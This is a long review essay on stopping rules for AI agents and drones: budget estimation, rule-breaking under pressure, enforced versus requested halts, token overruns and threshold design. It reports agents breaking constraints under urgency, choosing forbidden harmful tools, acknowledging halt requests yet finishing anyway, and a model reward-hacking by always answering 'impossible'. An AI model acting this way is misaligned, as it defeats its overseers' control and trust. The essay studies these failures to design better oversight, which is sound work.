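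Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B otherwise identical decisions with and without a sentence about money already spent. He also varied whether the prompt named the bias under study, whether the scenario was a textbook one or invented, and whether the model had an agreeable personality, a sceptical one or none, which produced twelve conditions with 160 trials each. The sentence made no difference in nine conditions and changed the rate of continuing by less than two percentage points in the other three, compared with about 35 points in people.

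The same model did imitate another human bias, conformity, when prompted. It never followed a group's obviously wrong answer in an ordinary task, but did so in 83% of trials when Bose told it that the task replicated a famous conformity experiment. Naming the sunk-cost experiment did not make it show the sunk-cost bias. Bose also cites a study by Pagliaro that found weak or negligible sunk-cost effects in eight models.

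Bose's question was easy, however, because his prompts stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project would be more cost-effective. A model with a mild sunk-cost bias might still have answered correctly. The two papers therefore conflict less than they seem to. Neither found escalation in a single model given the relevant figures. Barkett and colleagues found it only after adding a discussion between models or a character with a personal stake in the outcome.

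Neither experiment reproduces a long task, in which the agent has used the tokens itself and has to judge its own prospects. BAGEN comes closer, and its results don't look much like sunk-cost bias. The models were too optimistic before they had used any of their budget. As they used more, they more often overestimated how much they still needed and became more willing to declare failure. If past use were the main cause of their optimism, that optimism should have grown. A direct test would put agents in the same position with the same budget left, and vary only how much they had already used.

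The remedy depends on the cause. Hiding past spending from the agent might reduce sunk-cost bias but would do little about general optimism. A planner could correct for optimism by raising each estimate according to how far similar estimates fell short in the past.

### Breaking rules to finish

An agent may break its rules when it detects that it can't finish a task within them. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) gave agents rules that conflicted with what the user wanted, in tasks covering travel planning, web browsing, software tool use and a medical scenario. In one task, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without using a plane. In some tasks, no permitted plan could succeed, and the right response was to refuse and explain why.

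| Model | Rules kept, low pressure | Rules kept, high pressure | Goals reached, low pressure | Goals reached, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% |

All five models kept fewer rules under pressure. The count of goals reached includes goals that agents reached by breaking rules and justified refusals when no permitted plan existed. Jiang and Tang conclude that capable models trade safety for success. GPT-4o's results fit this, but three of the five models broke more rules and still reached fewer goals. Jiang and Tang suspect that the smallest model mostly forgot its rules.

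In the Tokyo task, the agent searched the train routes, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, and booked a flight as an exception. When the same task contained no urgent language, the agent refused and explained that it had no permitted route. This suggests that urgency matters, but it is a single example. In the main experiment, high-pressure tasks also made breaking a rule the most obvious way to succeed, so the table doesn't show the effect of pressure alone.

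In a preliminary study of travel planning, Jiang and Tang found that agents satisfied fewer of their constraints when runs went beyond fifty steps or when tools were unreliable, even without urgent language. Long runs can cause forgetting as well as pressure, so pressure may not fully explain the effect of run length.

Under high pressure, GPT-4o followed slightly fewer of the rules when its instructions repeated them prominently (51.1%) or when it reviewed its own plan first (52.9%) than it did without any help. Shielding the part of the agent that makes plans from urgent messages and failed attempts worked better, particularly for Gemini, which then followed 55.8% of the rules instead of 46.8%.

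*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in 979 simulated scenarios, each offering a safe tool and a harmful tool for the same task. The agent's instructions forbade the harmful tool and described the damage it would do. The safe tool always returned an error, and the system told the agent that the fault lay elsewhere. The researchers then increased the pressure over up to twelve messages, using six kinds that included time, money and a shortage of resources.

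The paper highlights four models: OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. All four became more likely to choose the harmful tool under pressure. On a measure of how readily a model makes that choice, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79.0%, and o3 scored lowest of the four. When the harmful tools had harmless-sounding names, o4-mini's score rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, even though the warnings about the tools stayed the same.

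An agent in these tests could write messages, but the run ended only when it used the harmful tool or the pressure messages ran out. The agent had no fallback action, such as handing the task back to a person. Agents might break fewer rules if they had an accepted way to stop, but the published design doesn't test this.

### Misjudging the odds and breaking the rules

Both failures can make an agent carry on too long, but they need different remedies. Suppose two agents each have 100 tokens left and need 600 more to finish. The first estimates that it needs only 80, so it continues. A better estimate would lead it to stop. The second correctly estimates that it needs 600 and continues by spending tokens it isn't allowed to use. Better estimates wouldn't help with the second agent, and might lead it to break the limit sooner.

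BAGEN measures only the first failure, because its agents worked without an enforced limit and had no rule to break. The pressure experiments mainly measure the second. In the Tokyo task the agent was right that no train would arrive in time, and in PropensityBench the system reported that the safe tool wasn't working. An agent could do well on one kind of test and badly on the other, so an owner needs both. Neither kind shows how often an agent breaks a limit on its own budget, though an experiment with a failing search tool, described in the next section, tests stopping more directly.

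None of these experiments tested the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The pressure experiments used models even older than those in BAGEN. Newer models may estimate better or follow rules more reliably, but BAGEN found only a weak link between skill and estimation, which is a reason not to assume they do.

### Can training teach a model to stop?

Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to classify positions in simple Sokoban puzzles by whether they could be finished within the budget. They tested it on 380 positions, half of them impossible. Before training, it identified only 4.7% of the impossible positions. After training on examples with correct answers, it identified about 87% of them and still classified about 95% of the feasible ones correctly.

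Teaching the model to estimate how many more tokens it would need was harder. Before training, its ranges contained the true number in 10.5% of feasible cases. Training on examples and then with rewards raised this to 47%, with the midpoint of the range typically off by 28%. Training on wider ranges could raise the success rate above 90%, but those ranges extended 1,000 tokens either side of the true number, which is of little use when the whole budget is 2,500 tokens.

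Training with rewards alone didn't work, because the model settled on always answering "impossible" instead of learning to estimate. Correctly answering "impossible" earned 0.2 points, while a correct range could earn up to 1.8 if it was narrow enough. A model that always answers "impossible" is right half the time, so it averages 0.1 points, more than the untrained model's 0.02. An agent with this habit would abandon every task.

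The researchers interpret the quick improvement on feasibility as a sign that the model already had the ability and only needed to learn how to express it. The untrained model's overall accuracy was 25.5%, worse than guessing, which supports the idea that it struggled with the form of the answer. But training may also have taught it what failure looks like specifically in Sokoban. When Lin and colleagues moved trained models between Sokoban and Search-R1, the models kept only 17% to 36% of their score on the original task. Training on SWE-bench itself brought accuracy to only 29%.

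These models learned to judge recorded runs. Lin and colleagues leave it to future work to use such estimates to guide an agent's decisions beyond ending the run.

In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to decide when to stop, in a setting where the agent stops because it knows enough rather than because it can't succeed. The model reads a conversation between a simulated doctor and patient, and decides after each answer whether the questioning should continue. A separate model then makes the diagnosis. The training objective multiplies the value of a correct answer by a factor of at most 1 for each extra step. If that factor is 0.95 and the chance of a correct diagnosis is 60%, another question is worth asking only if it raises the chance above about 63%.

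A model that simply copies good stopping decisions may learn the wrong lesson, such as stopping whenever a conversation is long. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues built pairs of nearly identical conversations:

1. They found a question whose answer raised the rate of correct diagnoses by at least 50%, and labelled that point "terminate".
2. They replaced that question and its answer with another pair that left the rate below 30%, and labelled the new version "continue".
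3. They had GPT-4o write an explanation for each label, and trained the model on the explanations as well as the decisions.

The two conversations are equally long, so length can't explain why the model should stop in one and continue in the other. The researchers did something similar for mathematics problems by removing several steps of reasoning. They report that their method was more successful and efficient than other ways of fine-tuning in both medicine and mathematics.

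Unlike BAGEN, their evaluation also compares each model with a fixed rule that stops after the same average number of steps. A model can beat this rule only by choosing better moments to stop, not by stopping earlier or later on average. An owner deciding between a fixed threshold and an agent's judgement could run the same test.

Building these pairs requires knowing the correct answer and measuring how often the model would reach it from each point. An operator could do this with past tasks whose results it can check, but it would have no such record for a new kind of task. The poor transfer in BAGEN suggests that training on other tasks would only partly make up for the missing record.

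## Must a limit on a language-model agent be enforced from outside?

The savings that Lin and colleagues calculated in BAGEN depended on ending each run the first time the model answered "impossible". In a live run, either the agent or the harness has to act on that answer. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested whether agents act on their own judgements when a search tool stops working. Most agents recognised the failure but kept searching.

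### A search tool that fails on schedule

Each agent answered questions that require two facts, such as where the director of a particular film was born. It could search a small knowledge base of ten paragraphs, look up a keyword in the current article, or submit an answer. The run ended after eight actions, and unanswered questions counted as wrong.

The researchers made the tool fail by replacing its results with paragraphs from other questions. The tool followed one of six schedules: it worked throughout, failed throughout, recovered after one, two or three failures, or began to fail at the third result. An agent that gave up at the first bad result would miss the recoveries, and one that never gave up would waste all its actions on a tool that stayed broken.

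After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy whether the result was useful or useless. The agent never saw this exchange. In the enforced version of the experiment, the harness withdrew the search tools for one turn after five "useless" judgements in a row, so the agent could only submit an answer.

### Evidence or the clock?

An agent that always answers at its sixth action seems to respond to failure, because on a broken tool the failures mount up as the actions do. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare decisions at the same step. Suppose an agent has seen five results and judged them in one of two ways:

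| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History A | useless | useless | useless | useless | useless |
| History B | useless | useful | useless | useless | useless |

An agent that stops based on elapsed time treats histories A and B alike. An agent that stops searching after five useless results in a row answers in A and keeps searching in B. If an agent answers in 60% of cases like A and 20% of cases like B, the contrast is 0.60 − 0.20 = +0.40.

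The researchers average this contrast over decisions made after three to six results. The average is zero for an agent that stops by the clock or at the deadline, and negative for one that answers more often after finding something useful, which may be sensible but isn't a response to the tool's failure. The rule of five can't take effect after only three or four results, so even a simulated agent that followed it exactly scored +0.38.

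### What the agents did when left alone

Every agent whose judgements the researchers recorded called a failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Four of the five main models called a paragraph with a supporting fact useful at least 77% of the time when they first saw it, and the fifth, Qwen2.5-7B, did so 57% of the time, so the agents weren't calling everything useless.

The models rarely acted on these judgements. When a tool never recovered, Qwen3-8B answered after five verdicts of "useless" in a row on 1 of 292 questions, and the larger Qwen3-32B did so on 19 of 284. Claude Haiku 4.5 used up its budget on 282 of the 284 questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it. When the harness stopped the model on those questions, it answered 114 correctly from memory.

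If the three smaller models had answered instead of searching further, they would have been right 15–17% of the time, compared with at most 7% for what they actually did. Overestimating what further searching would achieve doesn't fully explain why they continued. Llama-3.1-8B's own estimates favoured answering immediately at 595 points, but it did so at only 32 of them.

The agents' basic instructions left out both the limit of eight actions and the fact that an unanswered question counted as wrong. This could partly explain the agents' behavior, so the researchers also tried giving them more information.

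### Telling the agent more

They tested five additions to the instructions:

- **Permission:** the agent may answer from its own knowledge.
- **Budget:** permission, plus the eight-action limit, a counter of actions left and a warning that no answer counts as wrong.
- **Price:** the budget message, plus a charge of 0.05 points per search or lookup, with a correct answer worth 1 point.
- **Rule in words:** permission, plus an instruction to answer after five useless results in a row.
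- **Visible count:** the agent's latest verdict and its running count of useless results, with a request to choose between continuing and answering.

The rule stated in words is a binding threshold that no mechanism enforces, and the visible count is closer to an advisory threshold. The table shows the share of 300 questions answered correctly, averaged over the six schedules, and the range of the contrast across models.

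| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 19.2% | 26.3% | 44.8% | 50.9% | −0.11 to −0.02 |
| Permission | 21.3% | 26.9% | 42.3% | 51.7% | −0.32 to +0.01 |
| Budget | 32.8% | 31.2% | 46.4% | 58.1% | −0.20 to 0.00 |
| Price | 32.6% | 31.7% | 45.8% | 57.5% | −0.19 to +0.09 |
| Rule in words | 20.6% | 26.7% | 43.9% | 52.6% | −0.31 to +0.09 |
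| Visible count | 36.0% | 26.6% | 42.6% | not tested | −0.24 to −0.14 |
| Enforced rule | 23.7% | 32.8% | 47.4% | 57.2% | +0.33 to +0.37 |
| Budget and enforced rule | 37.5% | 33.7% | 47.8% | 57.8% | +0.19 to +0.27 |

Permission made Qwen3-8B give up too easily. On questions where the tool recovered after three failures, the model answered before seeing any real result 55% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B partly followed the rule in words, but the other two models answered early regardless of what they had judged. Showing the count didn't make any of the three smaller models stop on it.

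Stating the budget worked about as well as enforcing the rule for three of the models, and much better for Qwen2.5-7B. That model's main fault was answering too soon, often after a single useless result. The enforced rule couldn't correct this because it could only make an agent stop earlier, but the budget message led the model to keep searching.

Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 66.3% on 200 questions with a stated price, compared with 61.1% under the enforced rule and 51.8% unaided. It answered nearly every question, but its contrast was close to zero, so it wasn't responding to the evidence. Part of the improvement comes from formatting fixes that the earlier runs lacked.

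These results don't show that an agent can do without enforcement, because the harness ended every run after eight actions in all conditions. The agent could plan for this limit because it was informed of it in the budget message, but some agents still failed to. Despite the message, Qwen2.5-7B submitted no answer on 125 of 300 questions where the tool never worked, Llama-3.1-8B on 85, Qwen3-8B on 65 and Qwen3-32B on only two.

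### Doubling the budget

Success rates alone don't show whether an agent is responding to evidence or waiting for the deadline, so the researchers doubled the limit to 16 actions. When the budget was stated and the tool was broken, the three smaller models typically answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. Under the enforced rule, the typical stopping point stayed the same.

The table gives the number of searches and lookups when the tool never works. Success is averaged over three schedules: the tool works throughout, fails throughout, or recovers after two failures.

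| Model | Calls, budget stated | Success, budget stated | Calls, rule enforced | Success, rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.8 → 13.4 | 30.0% → 31.2% | 2.8 → 2.8 | 24.6% → 24.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.0 → 14.4 | 28.3% → 29.9% | 5.1 → 5.2 | 31.4% → 37.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.8 → 12.0 | 42.6% → 43.3% | 5.1 → 5.5 | 43.3% → 44.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.6 → 6.7 | 55.1% → 55.1% | 5.0 → 5.0 | 52.6% → 54.3% |

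An owner can simply state a deadline if searches are free, but one who pays for them has to choose the deadline carefully, because these agents will use much of whatever they are given.

Enforcing the rule takes three to five extra model calls per question, because the model must give a verdict after each result. If each call costs as much as a search, the rule is worse value than a stated budget. The researchers avoided most of these calls by using ordinary software to scan the agent's written reasoning for words that dismissed a result. This kept the success rate within one percentage point of the enforced rule's for three models, but Qwen2.5-7B rarely wrote its judgements down.

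### Partial exceptions

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only unaided model that partly stopped in response to the evidence. It answered 69 of 100 questions on a tool that never worked. The researchers hadn't saved most of its verdicts, so they calculated the contrast from when the tool actually failed and got +0.12. That is substantial, because the enforced rule scores only +0.08 to +0.19 for the open models by the same calculation.

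Sonnet 5 still ran out of actions on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule took effect. Enforcement raised its success rate on the broken tool from 40% to 51%, but the overall gain, from 63.2% to 65.3%, was not statistically significant. Sonnet 5 had the highest unaided success rate of the agents tested. Stronger models may therefore be better at stopping, but 100 questions with one model aren't enough to establish that.

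Extended reasoning made models stop earlier, but their decisions to stop were no better founded. With extended reasoning, Qwen3-32B answered 97% of questions when the tool never worked, up from 11% without it. But when the tool recovered after two failures, the model answered before getting any real result 47% of the time. Search-R1, which was trained specifically to search, used up its budget on 45% of questions when the tool never worked.

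### The enforced rule still relies on judgement

The harness in this experiment relied on the agent to judge whether the tool was working, then counted those verdicts and applied the stopping threshold. The agents were good at judging the tool but bad at applying a threshold, and the harness took over only the second task.

A rule that stops a search based on a model's verdicts about the results is only as reliable as those verdicts. Search-R1 labeled 89% of genuine results useless, so such a rule could easily cut off a search that is going well. When the researchers replaced the three smaller models' verdicts with random ones at the same overall rate, success fell by one to three percentage points.

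A simple outside check did about as well as the agents' verdicts in the main test. It called a result useless if it shared few words with the question, which is an easy way to spot a paragraph on an unrelated subject. The researchers also tried failures that stayed on topic, and there the agents' judgement was worth more:

| Success with on-topic failures | Unaided | Word check | Agent's verdicts |
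|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7% | 11.0% | 16.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.7% | 6.0% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.0% | 14.0% | 19.0% |

The limit of five failures also has to suit the tool. Zhang and colleagues chose it using practice questions where tools that recovered did so after at most three failures. When they tested a tool that recovered after exactly five, the harness withdrew it just before it would have worked. Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 41.0% without the harness to 19.7% with it, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 42.7% to 29.0%. Even good judgement about past results could not have prevented these false aborts.

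The scoring also favours the rule, because a wrong answer scored no lower than a missing one. Qwen3-8B was right about 15% of the time when it answered after five useless results. It should therefore report that it doesn't know if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 18% of the benefit from a right one. For Claude Haiku 4.5, which was right 40% of the time, the break-even point is about 67%.

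Giving the agents a slower backup search tool helped only some of them. On questions where the main tool never worked, Qwen3-32B had switched to the backup by its fourth action 95% of the time, compared with 17% for Llama-3.1-8B. Disabling the main tool after five useless results raised Llama-3.1-8B's success on those questions from 5% to 22%.

### Requested and enforced halts

An owner may also need to stop an agent for reasons unrelated to its progress. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, compared asking a running agent to halt with having the harness end the run. Across six models, agents stopped in 28 of 120 trials when asked, and the harness stopped them in 120 of 120.

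The second figure was guaranteed, because the harness ended the run as soon as it detected the halt notice. It does confirm that the software worked with six models, and in 60 trials without a notice the harness never ended a run by mistake. The first figure depends heavily on the model. One model stopped every time, and each of the other five stopped in at most 5 of 20 trials.

Ignoring the notice wasn't necessarily disobedience, because it arrived in the output of a tool, where an agent expects data. An agent that obeyed every instruction it found there would be easy to hijack. But in a separate test with two OpenAI models, Munirathinam also put the request directly into the conversation. Both models acknowledged it every time and finished the task anyway, so an owner can't count on an agent to honor a request, even one it has clearly received.

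### Budgets that overrun

Enforcement is less exact for tokens than for actions. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a system that gives each agent explicit limits and halts it when it exceeds one. The system can count a call's tokens only after the call ends, so an agent can go over its budget before the system can block the next call. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time it was halted.

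To guarantee a limit, the harness has to refuse any call that might exceed it. Suppose the budget is 40,000 tokens, the next call would send the model 10,000, and the harness caps replies at 6,000. That call could use 16,000 tokens, so the harness must refuse it if the agent has already used more than 24,000. Li and colleagues' 20% reserve has the same weakness.

Overruns also matter when one agent divides its budget among others. Ye and Tan require the shares to add up to no more than the whole budget, and report no violations in 50 trials. But that rule doesn't stop an agent from using more than its share. They suggest holding back 10–15% of the total for unexpected use. With the 100,000 tokens in that experiment, the reserve would be 10,000 to 15,000 tokens, which is less than the single overrun of 16,000.

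The main result shows how many tokens a few runaway tasks can use. Pairs of agents wrote and reviewed code for 70 problems, with either a budget of 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, or no token limit and six rounds. The tighter limits cut average use by 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The agents succeeded on 52.9% of the problems with the tighter limits and 60.0% without them. This difference was not statistically significant but could still be real.

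This saving more likely came from the cap on rounds and from telling the agents what they had left than from the 50,000-token budget. Under the limits, runs used less than a tenth of that budget on average, with a standard deviation of about 3,200 tokens, so hardly any can have come close to it. Without the limits, the standard deviation was about 73,000 tokens, twice the average, which suggests that a few enormous runs accounted for much of the token use.

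### Cancelling a run without stopping its actions

Cancelling a run doesn't necessarily stop the actions an agent has already started. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used frameworks for building agents. In every one, at least one kind of tool could still carry out its action after the framework had reported the run cancelled. This happened because the program had stopped waiting for the tool but hadn't stopped the tool itself.

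Timeouts varied more across frameworks. In three, an action could take effect after the deadline had passed. In a fourth, the caller had to wait until the late action finished. Another avoided the problem for some tools by not allowing a time limit on any tool it couldn't interrupt.

Khan tested the frameworks without language models, so his results show how they can fail but not how often they do. His remedy is a separate gate that must approve each action before it takes effect and refuses everything from a cancelled run. In his tests, it blocked all the failures he had found. Like the monitors in run-time assurance, the gate protects only against what it can detect, so every action has to pass through it.

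### Loops that no limit covers

A limit can also work as intended but apply to the wrong part of the program. Suppose a research agent may take ten turns each time it runs, and a second program sends its report back whenever the report fails a check. If the report never passes, the agent takes another ten turns after each rejection. After 20 rejections it has taken 210 turns without exceeding its limit.

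In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops of this kind. They confirmed 68 in 47 projects, and none of these loops had a reliable limit on the repeated steps. Most frameworks offer such limits, but developers had left them out, set them badly or put them outside the loop. In 26 cases, the loop ended only when the model produced the right kind of output. One program, for example, kept requesting a plan from a model until it received one it could parse.

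The 47 projects are less than 1% of those searched, though the search may have missed others. Hou and colleagues also studied code, not agents in use, so many of these loops may never have run away. But Ye and Tan cite a company whose two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, which cost $47,000. A limit on the whole task would have stopped this if the harness counted every agent's calls towards it.

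### Work left half done

Even a limit that works as intended can do damage if it interrupts an agent partway through a task. An agent moving customer records to a new database might delete a batch from the old one and lose its tools before writing that batch to the new one. Resuming can also cause problems. In two of the frameworks Khan tested, resuming a paused run repeated a step that had already taken effect, which could mean sending a payment twice.

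Munirathinam proposes that an agent asked to halt should take only the smallest step needed to leave things in a safe state, then report what it has done. A harness that ends the run immediately prevents this. The rule of five is a possible compromise, since it removed the search tools but let the agent submit an answer. The harness for the database agent could likewise block new deletions but let the agent finish or reverse the current batch. That work would need its own limit, or the agent could continue it indefinitely.

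## How should a threshold be set, and who may override it?

A harness that lets an agent clean up before it stops needs one limit for the work and another for the cleanup, and somebody has to calculate both. That effort is soon worthwhile if the agent runs thousands of similar tasks, but it may be wasted on a situation that will never recur.

Lawmakers face the same choice. A law can set a speed limit, or it can require drivers to go at a reasonable speed and leave a court to decide afterwards what was reasonable. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, calls the first a *rule*, because lawmakers fix its content before anyone acts, and the second a *standard*, because its content is decided later. A rule takes more work to write, but someone has to work out what a standard requires in every new case. Rules are therefore the better choice when the same situation recurs often, and standards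 when it is rare or takes many different forms.

Suppose a planner spends £3,000 working out a threshold that costs £1 per case to apply, while judging each case afresh costs £4. The threshold saves £3 a case, so it pays for itself after 1,000 cases. If it also leads to mistakes that judgement would have avoided, at an average cost of £2 a case, the planner needs 3,000 cases to break even. If those mistakes cost an average of £3 or more a case, the threshold never pays for itself. If instead mistakes made by judgement cost an average of £2 a case more than the threshold's, the planner breaks even after 600 cases.

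Kaplow separates when a law gets its content from how detailed it is. A threshold fixed in advance can likewise be one number or a long list of conditions, and more detail is worth the effort only if it prevents enough mistakes. A drone delivery company might write a detailed rule for low batteries, which it deals with every day, but let whoever is on duty decide what to do when a drone lands on a moving lorry.

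Some situations need a rule even though they are rare, because they develop too fast for anyone to judge them. Few pilots ever have an engine fail during take-off, but those who do have no time to weigh the options, so crews calculate V1 beforehand.

The threshold also depends on whether the agent can undo the decision. Pausing a language-model agent by mistake delays its work by a few minutes, so its owner can use a crude threshold and set it early. If the agent is about to delete a database, the threshold has to trigger before the deletion.

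When stopping is dangerous, the planner has to choose the fallback as carefully as the threshold. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) ask designers to plan how a machine will minimise risk once it leaves the conditions they designed it for. A robot submarine that has sunk too deep can rise, but a driverless car can't change extreme weather, so it needs another way to reduce the danger.

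### Setting the value from past runs

Suppose an agent needs 2 more units of resources to finish a task, and success is worth 10 units. Continuing is worth 10 times the chance of success, minus 2, so the agent should stop when the true chance falls below 20%. The tokens it has already used don't count in this calculation, which includes only the resources still needed.

The owner doesn't know the true chance, but can ask the agent for an estimate and compare past estimates with what happened. In this invented record, the owner let every run continue to the end.

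| Chance the agent reported | Runs | Share that succeeded | Average gain from continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 45% | +2.5 |
| 70% | 200 | 31% | +1.1 |
| 60% | 200 | 20% | 0 |
| 50% | 200 | 12% | −0.8 |
| 40% | 200 | 7% | −1.3 |

The threshold on the agent's reports should therefore be 60%. An agent that believed its own reports would continue until they fell to 20%, and would lose on average whenever it continued after reporting less than 60%. The owner doesn't have to make the agent less optimistic, as long as its optimism is consistent.

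The right threshold also depends on what stopping is worth. If the agent can hand in a partial answer worth 1, and a failed run leaves it with nothing, continuing is worthwhile only when the true chance of success is above 30%. The threshold then rises to a reported chance of about 70%.

With 200 runs in each row, the 20% figure has a sampling error of about 6 percentage points either way, which is precise enough to place the threshold somewhere between 50% and 70%. With 20 runs in the row, 4 successes would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 8% to 42%, and the owner would know little about where to stop.

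A bigger weakness is that future runs may differ from those in the record. Suppose the agent's search tool gets worse, and only 10% of the runs to which it gives a 60% chance of success now succeed. Those runs lose an average of 1 unit each. Or suppose the owner installs a better model whose estimates are accurate. Stopping it when it reports a 59% chance then gives up almost 4 units per run on average. The owner should therefore rebuild the record whenever the model, the tools or the type of task changes.

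The threshold also stops the owner from noticing such changes, because no run continues below it once it is in force. One remedy is to let a small random sample of runs continue where failure does little harm. In the example, continuing 50 runs that the agent rates at 50% loses 40 units on average, the value of four successful tasks. An owner with thousands of runs can absorb that loss, but one with a few dozen probably can't.

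If training rewards the agent for finishing tasks, and its runs end whenever it reports less than 60%, it may also learn to report 61%. A threshold on something other than the agent's own reports, such as the number of failed tests, is harder to get around.

### Margins, levels and delays

A reserve large enough for an average trip home is too small about half the time. Suppose a drone's return time follows a bell curve with a mean of 12 minutes and a standard deviation of 3 minutes. Each minute held in reserve costs the mission £1 in lost flying time, and running out on the way home destroys the £1,000 drone.

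| Reserve | Flights that run out | Average loss avoided by the last 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 17 minutes | 4.8% | – |
| 19 minutes | 1.0% | £38 |
| 21 minutes | 0.13% | £8.50 |
| 23 minutes | 0.01% | £1.20 |

Each step costs £2, so the owner should go up to 21 minutes but not to 23. Days of extreme wind are more common than a bell curve implies, which is a reason to choose slightly more than the calculated figure.

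The threshold also needs a margin for sensor error and delay. Hawkins and colleagues point out that readings may be noisy, late or biased by age, and advise keeping the machine within narrower limits than it can handle. Suppose a drone can't fly safely in wind above 12 metres per second. Its wind gauge can be wrong by 1 metre per second, and the wind can rise by another 1 in the 30 seconds between readings. The drone should therefore stop at a reading of 10, although on many days this means stopping in wind it could have handled.

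Separate warning and stop levels give people time to prepare. If a drone uses 3% of its charge each minute and its pilot needs two minutes to choose a landing site, the warning level must be at least 6 percentage points above the stop level. But pilots learn to ignore warnings if most of them aren't followed by a stop, so the expected response to a warning should be easy and useful, such as checking the weather at the landing site.

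A single level can also cause chattering, where an agent repeatedly stops and restarts. If drones stop flying when the wind reaches 10 metres per second and resume just below that, a gusty afternoon may ground and release them every few minutes. Hawkins and colleagues suggest a gap between the two levels, biased towards stopping early. The drones might stop at 10 and resume only after the wind has stayed below 8 for five minutes, which loses some flying time in safe conditions. A delay before stopping, like the one in ArduPilot's failsafe, uses up some of the reserve. During a 10-second delay, a drone flying away from home at 15 metres per second adds 150 metres to its return trip.

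Using several sensors can reduce both missed dangers and false alarms. Suppose each of three sensors misses a real danger 10% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| The agent stops when the alarm comes from | Dangers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor, with no others fitted | 10% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 0.1% | 14% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% |
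| All three | 27% | 0.01% |

Requiring two out of three sensors to agree misses fewer dangers and causes fewer false alarms than relying on one. However, the extra sensors add expense and weight, and the benefit shrinks if they can fail together. If ice disables all three in 2% of dangerous situations, the rule that stops on any single alarm will miss 2.1% of dangers instead of 0.1%. A thermometer and a camera are a better pair than two identical thermometers because they are less likely to fail at the same time.

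If the agent recalculates its threshold in flight, a wrong input can trigger the threshold too late. Adding a fixed charge level as a backup, as in PX4's recommended setting, limits the delay, but it will sometimes turn back a drone that is close to home and has charge to spare.

### Who may override it, and in which direction?

An override changes who decides once the agent reaches the threshold. The planner must settle who may use it, whether it allows stopping earlier or continuing longer, and what evidence it requires.

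| Form of override | Who decides | What it allows | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way override | The agent | Stopping earlier | The agent's own judgement |
| Second-party approval | Another person or program | Continuing past the threshold | A case that the other party accepts |
| Emergency authority | The captain | Breaking a rule in either direction | An emergency that requires immediate action |

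The planner also has to decide what happens when nobody answers. Frost, Goebel and Celaya, in *A Briefing on Metrics and Risks for Autonomous Decision-Making in Aerospace Applications*, reproduce a scale of ten levels of automation based on Thomas Sheridan's work. At level 5, the machine acts only if a person approves. At level 6, it acts unless a person vetoes the action within a limited time. If the operator is out of the room, a drone that needs approval to return will keep flying, while one that returns unless the operator objects will come home. When an agent asks to continue past a threshold and nobody answers, it should treat the request as refused.

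**One-way override.** The cap in the delegation model produces this arrangement. It gives up every case in which the agent correctly judges that it should continue, and a few of those may be very valuable. The owner can test whether the agent recognises them. In the earlier example, where finishing costs 2 and success is worth 10, suppose the agent picks out 20 stopped runs as exceptions and the owner lets them continue. If three succeed, the exceptions cost 40 and earn 30, so the agent shouldn't have the right to make them. If more than one in five succeeds, the threshold is stopping runs worth finishing, and the owner should add whatever the agent uses to identify them to the rule.

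An agent with a one-way override can also stop too soon, like the small Sokoban model that learned to call every puzzle impossible. The owner can check for this by letting a random sample of the runs the agent stopped early continue to the threshold. This works for cheap computer tasks, but it would be reckless to make a drone fly on after it has reported a fault.

A second party whose approval is required may be too slow or know too little. Hawkins and colleagues report that a human driver can take about 35 seconds to stabilise the steering after taking over from an automated car, which travels more than a kilometre in that time at 110 kilometres an hour. They also warn that an operator who doesn't understand what a machine is doing may override a safe decision and make things worse. People are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely needs them, and they lose skill without practice. The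 surge in requests from Waymo cars during a power cut showed that even people who answer quickly can fall behind when all the machines send requests at once.

These problems rule out asking for approval in sudden dangers, but a slow decline leaves time to ask. If an answer takes five minutes and the drone uses 3% of its charge a minute, the drone should ask when its charge is 15 percentage points above the threshold and turn back if it hears nothing. Approvals should also be limited, for example to one extension of 10% of the budget, because repeated extensions could remove the threshold altogether.

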